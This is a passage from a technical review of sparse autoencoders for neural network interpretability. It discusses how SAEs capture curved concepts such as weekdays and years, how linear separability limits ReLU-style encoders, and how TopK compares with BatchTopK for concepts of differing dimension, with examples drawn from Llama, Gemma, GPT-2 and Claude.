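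If two latents can be active at once, three atoms can rebuild the circle exactly. Every point on the circle lies between two of the three arrows from the earlier examples, so it can be written as a sum of non-negative multiples of those two. For example, the point at 60° is w₁ + w₂, and the point at 30° is 1.15w₁ + 0.58w₂.

This is close to capture, but the definition allows only two atoms for a circle, which is too few because SAE codes can't be negative. Two atoms with non-negative codes reach only the wedge between them, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three. A ReLU encoder can't compute the codes for three atoms in one step. It can do so for four atoms if two point in opposite directions along each axis, because each latent then only has to compute the positive or negative part of one coordinate.

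A dictionary of twelve atoms also rebuilds the circle exactly, using the two atoms nearest to each point. Its normalised error is 0 and its L0 is 2, the same as with three atoms. But each latent is active on only a sixth of the circle, compared with two thirds when there are three atoms. Since these two usual scores are the same for both dictionaries, we can't tell from a good reconstruction how an SAE has stored the concept.

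An L1 penalty favours the narrower latents, because the latents' activities add up to 1.02 on average with twelve atoms, compared with 1.65 with three. Dorrell describes this pressure towards one atom per ray.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a small reconstruction error implies capture if the dictionary meets two conditions. It must already contain a group of atoms that spans exactly the space the shape occupies, and its atoms must meet the coherence condition that guarantees unique codes. These conditions assume much of what we want to find out. A dictionary of twelve atoms around a circle fails the coherence condition, because neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and the limit for two active atoms is 1/3. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised step-by-step search.

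### What SAEs did with known shapes

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first used synthetic data. They made 48 shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of ring doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape at a random orientation in 128 dimensions and rescaled the shapes to the same typical size, so that large ones wouldn't dominate the error. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million data points, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

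The capture score is the share of one shape's variance that the few best-fitting latents reconstruct without the others. It was highest near k = 4. With fewer active latents, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With many more, several redundant latents were active at each point, causing dilution.

The best score doesn't mean that the SAE captured the shapes exactly. The shapes take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so rebuilding four of them exactly needs about ten active latents. With k = 4, an SAE has roughly one active latent per shape, so its reconstruction must have some error. Another analysis, based on which latents were active together, separated the shapes most cleanly when k was between about 8 and 16.

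The test was also fairly easy in one respect. The embedding dimensions of all 48 shapes add up to about 126, so the shapes could almost fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping. A language model probably packs its concepts much more tightly.

### What SAEs did with Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, and two variants of TopK called BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each input, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used those that accounted for more than 85% of the variance.

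To find the shapes, the researchers wrote prompts that differed mainly in one concept, such as "They are 30 years old" with the age varied. They did the same for temperatures, weekdays, years, colours and places, and used existing texts for formality, sentence length and political bias. The activations for weekdays formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface.

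None of the SAE types captured these shapes compactly. As the researchers added latents one at a time, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's embedding dimension, and then levelled off. They call this dilution. However, they averaged the results over shapes and SAE types, which could hide a shape that some SAE did capture compactly. The prompts also varied in more than one way. The weekday prompts, for example, included different times of day, so some of the extra latents may represent the time.

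In most of the SAEs, for example, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, so they repeated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at a single repeating latent could easily miss that it belongs to a representation of time. However, the ten-year pattern may partly reflect how the years are written. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so the last token of "1987" is just "7", and the researchers took their activations from the last token.

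For the weekdays, the regions where latents were active also depended on the encoder. Their boundaries looked flat for the L1 SAE and angular for the TopK SAE, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example of dilution. One temperature latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects," is active at one end of the curve, while another responds to extreme heat at the other end. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the network represents temperature on a single scale from cold to hot.

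Gurnee and colleagues found a tidier arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where ten latents with overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65, covered the whole curve of character counts. About two were active at a time, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely, apart from slight kinks. The researchers first noticed the curve through these latents. Still, they say that splitting a simple quantity into many latents and interactions imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand the model.

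### Finding the latents that belong together

If an SAE has spread a shape over many latents, someone has to work out which latents belong together. Grouping latents whose atoms point in similar directions fails for a shape that the SAE has captured well, because the atoms then act as coordinates and may be perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. Simple counts can mislead, because latents for umbrellas and puddles might often be active in the same texts only because both appear in texts about rain. To separate direct from indirect links, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern s of active and inactive latents a probability

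p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j tend to be active together once the other latents are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If a "rain" latent fully explains why "umbrella" and "puddle" occur together, the coupling between those two is zero.

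The couplings within a group should be mostly positive if the group captures a shape, because all the latents work together. They should be mostly negative if the SAE has shattered the shape, because a point in one patch isn't in the others. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs when they form groups, so they can find both captured and shattered shapes. They then check whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions.

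On Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text.

They compared the couplings with four other measures of similarity, using the three best latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. The couplings gave clear groups, as did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but the cosine similarity between atoms did not. The comparison used only nine latents, and an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so the result can't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation.

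The method works worst in dilution, where it is most needed, because the mixed couplings don't form clear groups and a latent that takes part in several shapes can falsely link them. Negative couplings are also ambiguous, because latents for French and German text would exclude each other even if no curve connected the two languages. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, and Goodfire writes that processing the latents after training probably isn't the most efficient way to find shapes.

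### A defence of SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs have failed. An SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the shapes in them, even if no single latent reveals one. So it has found these concepts on the weakest reading, and also on the looser one if someone can identify the right groups of latents.

They argue that this explains some well-known problems with SAEs. One is that training runs with different random starting points learn different latents. If the three arrows that rebuild the circle all turn by 60°, they rebuild it just as well, but no new arrow has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one. The two dictionaries would therefore have no atoms in common by the 0.7 threshold that Peng and colleagues used.

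To test this, Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs with one another. The atoms matched poorly, and so did the latents' activity on random text. But on inputs from a single shape, the arrangement of the points was very similar across SAEs. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that curved concepts cause most of the instability, because any SAEs that reconstruct the shape accurately should produce similar arrangements.

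The same argument could explain why steering a model with a single latent often works poorly. Suppose the activation is at (1, 0) on a circle and the goal is to move it to (0, 1). Adding the atom (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% too far from the centre and only halfway to the target angle. Adding enough of the atom would turn the activation in roughly the right direction, but would give it a length the network never normally produces. Staying on the circle also requires reducing the first coordinate. The results from Wurgaft and colleagues support this explanation for ordered concepts, though their experiments compared paths between averages and did not test SAE latents.

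Bhalla and colleagues suggest that automatically generated descriptions of latents are often poor because each latent shows only part of a shape. If so, researchers would need to describe groups of latents instead, and they would have to find those groups first.

### Whether shapes use up the dictionary

Curved concepts may also make it harder to find other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the dictionary as a limited supply of latents that training divides among concepts. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and nᵢ latents reduce its loss to Lᵢ(nᵢ), the best division minimises

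Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

for a fixed total number of latents, N. If every concept is a direction that is either present or absent, one latent removes all the loss that can be removed. The SAE then finds the N most common concepts, in keeping with the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. For a curved concept, extra latents can keep reducing the loss by covering the shape in smaller patches. A very common shape could therefore take latents that would otherwise go to rare concepts.

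Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i^(1+α), and the loss for each shape falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. The number of concepts found by an SAE with N latents then grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 25 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common shape and otherwise simple concepts, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the one shape.

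This is a serious problem for the view that one large dictionary is enough, but only if real SAEs have such a small β, and Michaud and colleagues do not establish whether they do. When they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with 6–8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the highest-dimensional spheres could use at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in strength, with distances from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic and probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in real SAEs.

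The four-atom solution for the circle also uses two latents per dimension. The shape of the receptive fields may explain why the SAEs stopped there. In a plane, a ReLU latent that is active at a point 0.5 from the centre must also be active over an arc of at least 151° at distance 2, because its boundary is a straight line. It therefore can't cover a narrow range of angles at every distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues ran these tests with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE, which can separate points by angle, might keep dividing the shape among more latents.

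The value of α is just as uncertain. In two public SAEs for Gemma 2, the activity of latents fell with rank i roughly as 1/i^0.57 and 1/i^0.74. Michaud and colleagues took this to suggest that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula the exponent equals 1 + α, so these values would make α negative, and the problem would not arise. Michaud and colleagues also warn that absorption and the splitting of shapes distort the frequencies of latents, which may therefore differ from those of the network's concepts.

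If many latents were crowded onto one curve, neighbouring atoms should be almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in SAEs for Gemma 2. In one of these SAEs, the latents whose atoms had a very close neighbour were next to dead latents, and many responded to single digits or letters. SAEs for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had more nearly parallel atoms, but these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. The check is also less sensitive to shapes of higher dimension, because thousands of latents can spread over such a shape without their atoms becoming almost parallel.

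## Whether real concepts can be separated by a flat boundary

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on simple data, a set of points in a plane, with concepts that were not all linearly separable. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders failed as predicted, and TopK autoencoders did worse than the theory suggests they should. It is much less certain that trained networks contain concepts that aren't linearly separable.

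### Six clusters in a plane

The data are six clusters, each standing for one concept, placed around the origin at 60° intervals. Their distances from the origin alternate between 1 and 3. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in every direction, so they hardly overlap. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on 700,000 points per cluster, at a range of sparsity levels, and scored the latents by F1.

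The three far clusters form the corners of a triangle. The point on each side closest to the origin is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 away, and a near cluster lies in the same direction at a distance of 1, so all three near clusters are inside the triangle. A half-plane that contains none of the corners contains no part of the triangle, so any half-plane that contains a near cluster must also contain at least one far cluster.

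A single half-plane that points straight at a near cluster can't contain it without also containing two far ones. Measured along that direction, the near cluster is at 1, the far clusters on either side of it are at 1.5, and the other three are at −0.5 or below. The half-plane's precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.5. If we turn the half-plane by 30° towards one of the two far clusters, the near cluster is at 0.87, that far cluster is at 2.60, and the other four are at 0 or below. A cutoff of 0.43 then includes only one far cluster along with the near one, so precision rises to 1/2 and F1 to 0.67.

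The trained SAEs did worse than this. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored at most 0.5 for the near cluster but reached 1 for the far cluster. Each score combines the five best latents for a cluster, so a single latent might have scored higher. Training also does little to push latents toward the helpful tilt. Clusters at distances 1 and 3 are easier to reconstruct when a latent's activity grows in proportion to distance, which requires a boundary through the origin. The half-plane on one side of such a boundary covers 180°, or about three of the six clusters, whichever way it points, so its F1 is about 0.5.

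All the SAEs reached similar reconstruction errors, although they differed greatly in what they isolated. The problem would hardly show up in the error, because the near clusters contribute only a tenth of the data's average squared distance from the origin, which is about 5. An SAE that ignored all three near clusters and reconstructed the far ones perfectly would still have a normalised error of only 0.10.

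Two ReLU latents together can mark a near cluster that neither can isolate alone. Suppose the near cluster is at 60°. One latent could be active on the half-plane from 30° to 210°, which contains the clusters at 60°, 120° and 180°, and the other on the half-plane from −90° to 90°, which contains those at −60°, 0° and 60°. Each latent alone detects the near cluster with an F1 of 0.5, but only the cluster at 60° activates both. ReLU therefore fails this test if a single latent must match the concept, but could pass if a combination of latents counts.

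Hindupur and colleagues also compared the complete codes of different points. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the codes from three of the clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm merged them. Similar codes may still differ in the one latent that matters, so a suitable pair could exist. But someone would have to know which pair to look for.

### Why TopK did poorly too

The six clusters lie in six different directions, so they meet the assumption behind TopK. With k = 1 and one latent aimed at each cluster, every latent would be active over a 60° wedge and have an F1 close to 1. In the experiment, however, TopK scored rather poorly on both near and far clusters. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that its latents varied in quality, since the best one captured the far cluster quite well.

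The choice of k probably also mattered. The smallest value in the experiment was 4, although each point belongs to just one cluster and has only two coordinates. TopK sets positive latents to zero only when there are more than k of them. With six latents, one pointing toward each cluster, only about three are positive at any point, so TopK with k = 4 behaves exactly like ReLU.

With more latents, they would again compete to be among the k that are active. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions, and n is at least 2k, each is active over a fraction k/n of the circle. For that fraction to be a 60° wedge, there would have to be 24 latents with k = 4, or 384 with k = 64, which is three times as many as the SAE had. Even with k = 4, spreading 24 latents around the circle would do little to reduce the training loss, because a handful can already reconstruct the whole plane.

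When many latents could be active, TopK learned an even simpler solution, using two latents as perpendicular coordinates for all the data. Since activities can't be negative, this works only if the bias moves the starting point to a corner outside the data. Both latents are then active on every data point, so each has a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29 for any one cluster. TopK's regions could have isolated these clusters, but its training objective didn't require it to. SpaDE, the encoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed for such data, reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster.

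### Evidence from trained networks

The experiment matters only if networks arrange some of their concepts in a similar way. Hindupur and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence that they do: information carried by magnitude, circular concepts such as weekdays, and hierarchical categories.

The clearest case of a network storing information in magnitude comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks, whose memory vectors had 48 or 64 entries, gave each token the same direction at every position and marked its position by scaling that direction. For example, if the scales for the first two positions are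 1 and 0.1, the sequence "ab" becomes a + 0.1b, where a and b are the directions of the two tokens. To repeat the sequence, the network reads out the token with the largest scale, removes it from memory and reads the next. The researchers call this an onion representation.

Editing the memory confirmed this. When one token was swapped for another at the scale for its position, networks with 64 memory entries repeated the edited sequence correctly 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked in these networks, but worked every time in networks with 1,024 entries.

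In the simplified version with two scales, no flat boundary can isolate the concept "a in second position". The sequences "aa" and "ba" have this concept, and their activations are 1.1a and b + 0.1a. The sequence "ab" lacks it, but mixing the other two activations gives

0.9 × 1.1a + 0.1 × (b + 0.1a) = a + 0.1b,

which is exactly the activation for "ab". Because "ab" lies on the straight line between "aa" and "ba", any half-space that contains those two also contains "ab". A group of half-spaces that must all be active fails for the same reason, so this case is harder than the near clusters.

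The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained could use a different scale for each entry of the memory, so they may not follow this example exactly. But both linear and nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once from the networks with 64 entries.

This result shows that networks can learn such concepts, but it's weak evidence that language models do. The small networks were short of space, because storing 30 possible tokens in nine positions would need about 270 directions. Larger networks used ordinary linear subspaces. The contents of an onion also have to be read in order, which makes it unsuitable for general storage. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, but they point out that language models also have to fit many concepts into limited space.

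A flat boundary can separate each concept on a circle from the others. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is at 1 along its own direction and its neighbours are at 0.62. A flat boundary at 0.81 isolates Tuesday, with a margin of 0.19 on each side. The margin shrinks as more concepts share the circle, to 0.07 for the twelve months and 0.00007 for the days of the year, so noise would make individual dates inseparable in the plane of the circle. Bending can make concepts easier to separate. For example, a half-space can isolate the middle cluster of three if that cluster is slightly off the line through the other two. The bends in the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku may help in the same way.

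Flat boundaries can sometimes separate concepts in a hierarchy too. If "dog" has its own direction and each breed adds another, flat boundaries can isolate both "dog" and the breeds. But if the network places a dog of unspecified breed at the average of all the breeds, that point lies inside the shape whose corners are the breeds, just as the near clusters lie inside the triangle. No half-space can then contain it without also containing at least one breed, though a half-space might still contain all dogs and nothing else.

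Zhang and colleagues looked at real hierarchies in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using groups of tokens such as those that start with "st" and those that start with "s". They chose a latent for each group in the same way as for single letters. If the latents followed the hierarchy, the narrow group's latent would be active on only some of the inputs that activate the broad group's latent. This was true of 0.8% of 58,104 pairs, and in 39% both groups had the same latent. However, the training objective also works against hierarchies, so we can't conclude from these figures that flat boundaries were the obstacle.

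Zhang and colleagues also measured linear separability by fitting a flat boundary to each labelled class in embeddings of photographs. Tench, a kind of fish, was the easiest of the ten classes to separate. Yet in one set of ReLU SAEs, the best single latent for tench had an F1 of only 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. A low score for a ReLU latent is therefore not good evidence that a flat boundary can't separate the concept.

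### Why a network might need flat boundaries

The way networks compute gives a general reason to expect flat boundaries. A neuron in the next layer processes the activation much as a ReLU latent does, so it can be active for exactly one concept only if that concept is linearly separable. A network that needed to pick out a near cluster would therefore have the same difficulty as the SAE, and training would favour an arrangement that made the cluster easier to separate.

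One extra dimension would be enough to isolate a near cluster with a flat boundary. Suppose the network places the three near clusters at a height of 1 in that dimension and leaves the far ones at 0. We can then choose one near cluster and score every cluster by its position along the chosen cluster's direction plus twice its height. The chosen cluster scores 3, the other two near clusters and the two far clusters next to the chosen one score 1.5, and the remaining far cluster scores −3. A flat boundary at a score of 2.25 separates the chosen cluster from the rest. Activations in language models have thousands of dimensions, so there may often be room for an extra dimension like this.

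This argument has limits, because a network needn't read each concept with a single neuron. Two neurons can mark a near cluster, just as two latents can, and a later layer can combine them. A concept may also become linearly separable only later in the network's computation. In the onion networks, the second token is hard to read at first, but a linear classifier can read it once the first token is gone. An SAE trained on the earlier activation would have to find the concept before it is linearly separable, even though the network eventually reads it linearly.

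Limited space could also prevent a network from separating concepts with flat boundaries. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the claim that a network stores concepts as directions from the claim that a weighted sum can read them back. Researchers often treat these as one claim. A weighted sum can still read concepts whose directions overlap somewhat. If "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". But weighted sums can't read every concept perfectly once there are more concepts than dimensions.

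Suppose there are m concepts, of which at most k are present at once. A search for the sparsest code can recover all their strengths from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that reading every concept with a weighted sum, to within a fixed error ε, requires at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Ignoring constants, the second number is larger by a factor of k/log k, which is about 13 for k = 50.

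The proof shows that with too few dimensions, any large enough selection of concepts contains a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. Counting these pairs shows that at least 2k concepts each disturb the reading of the same concept by that much. At least k of them push it in the same direction, so when an input contains those k concepts, their effects add up to more than ε. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to concepts that are either present or absent, and to readers with a bias and an activation function, so it also applies to ReLU latents.

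A network could therefore store more concepts as directions than flat boundaries can separate. But the same work shows that a network can store a great many concepts without exceeding that limit. Having dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read m concepts linearly, so for a fixed k the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The lower bound also assumes that linear reading must work for every combination of k concepts, but a network has to handle only the combinations that occur.

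### What would settle the question

A decisive test would first confirm that a large network uses a concept at a given layer, by changing the concept there and checking that the output changes as expected. Researchers would then fit the best flat boundary to labelled activations, without an SAE. If that boundary failed on new inputs but a curved one worked, no ReLU or JumpReLU latent at that layer could isolate the concept. One such case would show that these encoders can't isolate every concept. Estimating how much they miss would require a large sample of concepts, chosen without regard to their shape.

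The labels would have to match the concept the network uses. Otherwise, a mismatch could look like a failure of linear separability, as when stones are labeled white or black but the Othello network represents them as "my" or "your" stones.

The same test could show why an SAE missed a concept. If a flat boundary isolates the concept but no ReLU latent does, as may have happened with the tench, the problem is the training or its objective. A different receptive field would be necessary only if no flat boundary could isolate the concept.

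## Whether concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy

Even if a flat boundary separates a concept from everything else, an SAE may reconstruct the concept badly, because each latent adds only one direction to the reconstruction. The number of latents a concept needs depends on its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, so Hindupur and colleagues expect it to perform poorly if a network's concepts differ in dimension. Their synthetic experiment supports this, but there is less evidence that language models contain concepts of very different dimensions.

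### Too many latents for one concept and too few for another

Suppose a network marks French text by adding a fixed direction to the activation, sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly. This yes-or-no concept varies along a line, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 and one latent can reconstruct it. Weekdays on a circle vary in two directions, so their intrinsic dimension is 2. (This counts the directions that a shape takes up, which Bhalla and colleagues call its embedding dimension.)

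With TopK and k = 32, an input that contains only the French concept still has about 32 active latents, and all but one of them can only fit noise or split the concept into finer pieces. If an input contains a concept that varies in 126 directions, 32 latents can't cover them all, but raising k to 126 would add even more unneeded latents on the first input.

The problem should be milder when an input contains many concepts, because the SAE then needs enough latents for their combined dimension, which varies less relative to its average than the dimension of a single concept does. Suppose 90% of concepts have dimension 1 and the rest have dimension 10. An input with one concept needs 1.9 latents on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. An input with 20 independent concepts needs an average of 38, with a standard deviation of 12. Setting k to 38 would be wrong for most of these inputs,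 but usually by less than half.

### Five clusters of different dimension

Hindupur and colleagues tested the harder case, in which each input contains just one concept. Their data were five round clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Each cluster included all the directions of the clusters with fewer dimensions. All five had the same total variance, so those with more dimensions varied less in any one direction. The SAEs had 512 latents, and the researchers calculated the normalised error for each cluster separately.

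TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error for a cluster fell below 20% only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and kept the error below 20% for nearly all clusters across a range of sparsity penalties. With weaker penalties, some of their latents were active for several clusters, but this isn't clearly a fault when the clusters share directions.

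The experiment locates TopK's threshold only coarsely, because the researchers tested only powers of two for k, from 4 to 256, and each cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two. For the largest cluster, which has 126 dimensions, they tried k = 64 and k = 128 but nothing in between, so the error could have fallen below 20% at any point from about half the cluster's dimension to just above it. For example, an SAE that always used the same k perpendicular directions would leave a share of 1 − k/126 of the variance unexplained, which first falls below 20% at k = 101.

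A better dictionary would need far fewer active latents. Suppose it has two latents with opposite atoms for each axis of the data, as in the four-atom solution for the circle. This takes 252 latents for 126 dimensions, and TopK keeps the k largest coordinates of each point. If a round cluster has a normal distribution centred on the origin, the largest third of its coordinates account for slightly more than 80% of its variance, so k = 42 would be enough for the largest cluster. The clusters in the experiment had centres away from the origin, which would take some additional latents. Still, the failure at k = 64 suggests that TopK failed partly because of its training, and not just because of its fixed budget.

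The experiment also measured only reconstruction, so a TopK SAE that reconstructed a cluster poorly could still have had a latent that was active only for that cluster.

### Weekdays and months

Any two one-dimensional concepts together span a plane, so a plane in a network's activations isn't necessarily a two-dimensional concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a stricter definition, under which a concept is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might.

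To search for such concepts, they grouped the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 small by cosine similarity and looked at what each group reconstructed on its own. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to calculate. Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In GPT-2, the activations also varied in intensity, which changed the circle's radius. The full structure was therefore more like a cone, which takes up three dimensions.

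Later work has weakened the weekday example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between them, as if there were seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smoother changes at layer 28, close to the output. Points between two days don't seem to represent the time of day, since 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. When a prompt left the day uncertain, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the circle.

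Gupta and colleagues don't dispute the circular arrangement, and seven points on a circle still span a plane. But an SAE can give each of the seven spokes its own latent, with only one active at a time. A concept's dimension is therefore a good guide to how many active latents it needs only if its activations fill those dimensions. An SAE can even represent a continuous circle with one active latent at a time if many narrow latents tile it, as Bhalla and colleagues describe, though the reconstruction is approximate.

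Whether a concept occupies one dimension or three hardly matters for an SAE with k = 32. Engels and colleagues said it was unclear why they hadn't found more interpretable multi-dimensional concepts. There may be few of them, or the search may have missed concepts with more than two dimensions because it looked at only two at a time.

### Refusal along several axes

Hindupur and colleagues also cite refusal as a concept with several dimensions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations before training to those after, and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

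In later layers, the largest direction alone predicted quite accurately whether the model would refuse. Some of the smaller directions responded to other properties of the request, such as a fictional or hypothetical framing, or an instruction to play a role. The researchers also counted how many directions were needed to account for a chosen share of the change. With ordinary supervised training, this number was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20.

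This shows that training changed the activations in several directions, but not that refusal is a single concept with several dimensions. Fictional framing and role-playing could be separate one-dimensional concepts that influence refusal. To tell which is true, one would have to apply the definition of irreducibility and check whether the directions vary independently. Pan and colleagues also measured only what the training changed, so their method would miss any part of the concept that the model already had.

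None of this evidence includes a concept with dozens of dimensions, as the larger clusters in the synthetic experiment had. The visual concepts in *Structuring Sparsity* typically had two to four dimensions, though the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar needed different values of k.

### Sharing the budget across inputs

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) also relaxes TopK's fixed limit of k active latents per input. During training, the SAE keeps the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another.

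For example, a batch of two inputs with k = 2 allows four active latents in all. The first input contains a one-dimensional concept and some noise, with latent values of 5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The second contains a three-dimensional concept, with values of 2, 2 and 2. TopK would keep two values from each input, but BatchTopK keeps the 5 and all three 2s, so it captures both concepts in full and drops the noise.

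But BatchTopK allocates the budget according to the size of the values, not the number of dimensions. If the second concept were fainter, with three values of 0.3, all four places would go to the first input. The faint concept would get no latents, whereas TopK would have given it two.

To estimate how much sharing would help with the five clusters, we can again use the dictionary with two latents per axis and assume that every cluster is centred on the origin. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK would give the clusters about 5, 12, 24, 44 and 74 latents. The largest cluster would have a normalised error of about 4%, compared with 27% for TopK with k = 32. So BatchTopK could largely solve the problem in that experiment, but only because all the clusters have the same total variance. A high-dimensional concept with little variance could still get too few latents.

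Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did with the same average number of active latents. The number of active latents per input ranged from 1 to more than 80, and many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. This variation doesn't show that BatchTopK matches the dimension of each concept, because some inputs may contain more concepts than others. The researchers didn't test it on concepts of known dimension.

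These results favor BatchTopK over TopK for reconstruction. However, *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) argues that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but extreme values displace latents that are active more steadily. The paper's alternative limits which latents can be selected.

BatchTopK can adapt to concepts of different dimension, but it loses the more flexible regions that let TopK separate concepts by angle. After training, it replaces the competition within a batch with a single threshold for all latents, so that the code for an input doesn't depend on the other inputs. Each latent is then active on one side of a flat boundary, as with JumpReLU.

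### What a wrong L0 does to the dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE learns the wrong atoms if its L0, the average number of atoms active per input, is unsuitable. This happens even with BatchTopK, which lets the number of active atoms vary between inputs.

The first experiment used five perpendicular concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so that an input contained two on average. With an average L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary even when it started there. The atoms for four of the concepts tilted towards the fifth if it tended to appear with them, and away from it if it tended to be absent when they were present.

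An example shows why this lowers the error. Suppose two perpendicular concepts both have strength 1, half of the inputs with concept 2 also contain concept 1, and only one latent can be active. An atom that points along concept 2 leaves a squared error of 1 when both concepts are present and 0 when concept 2 is alone, for an average of 0.5. An atom halfway between the two concepts leaves an error of 0 when both are present and 0.5 when concept 2 is alone, for an average of 0.25. An L0 that is too low can therefore lead the autoencoder to merge concepts even without a penalty on the size of the activities.

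In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of which were present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed concepts in every latent. The SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the wrong one. An L0 of 18 also mixed some concepts but left many latents correct. The SAE still learned the right concepts when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but raising it from 2 to 11 didn't fully repair the dictionary.

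If these results carry over to concepts with several dimensions, TopK's fixed k could do more harm than the cluster experiment shows. Where k is too small for a high-dimensional concept, training could favor mixing it with other concepts that often appear on the same inputs. Simple concepts could then lose their clean latents too. This is a conjecture, because these tests used only one-dimensional concepts.

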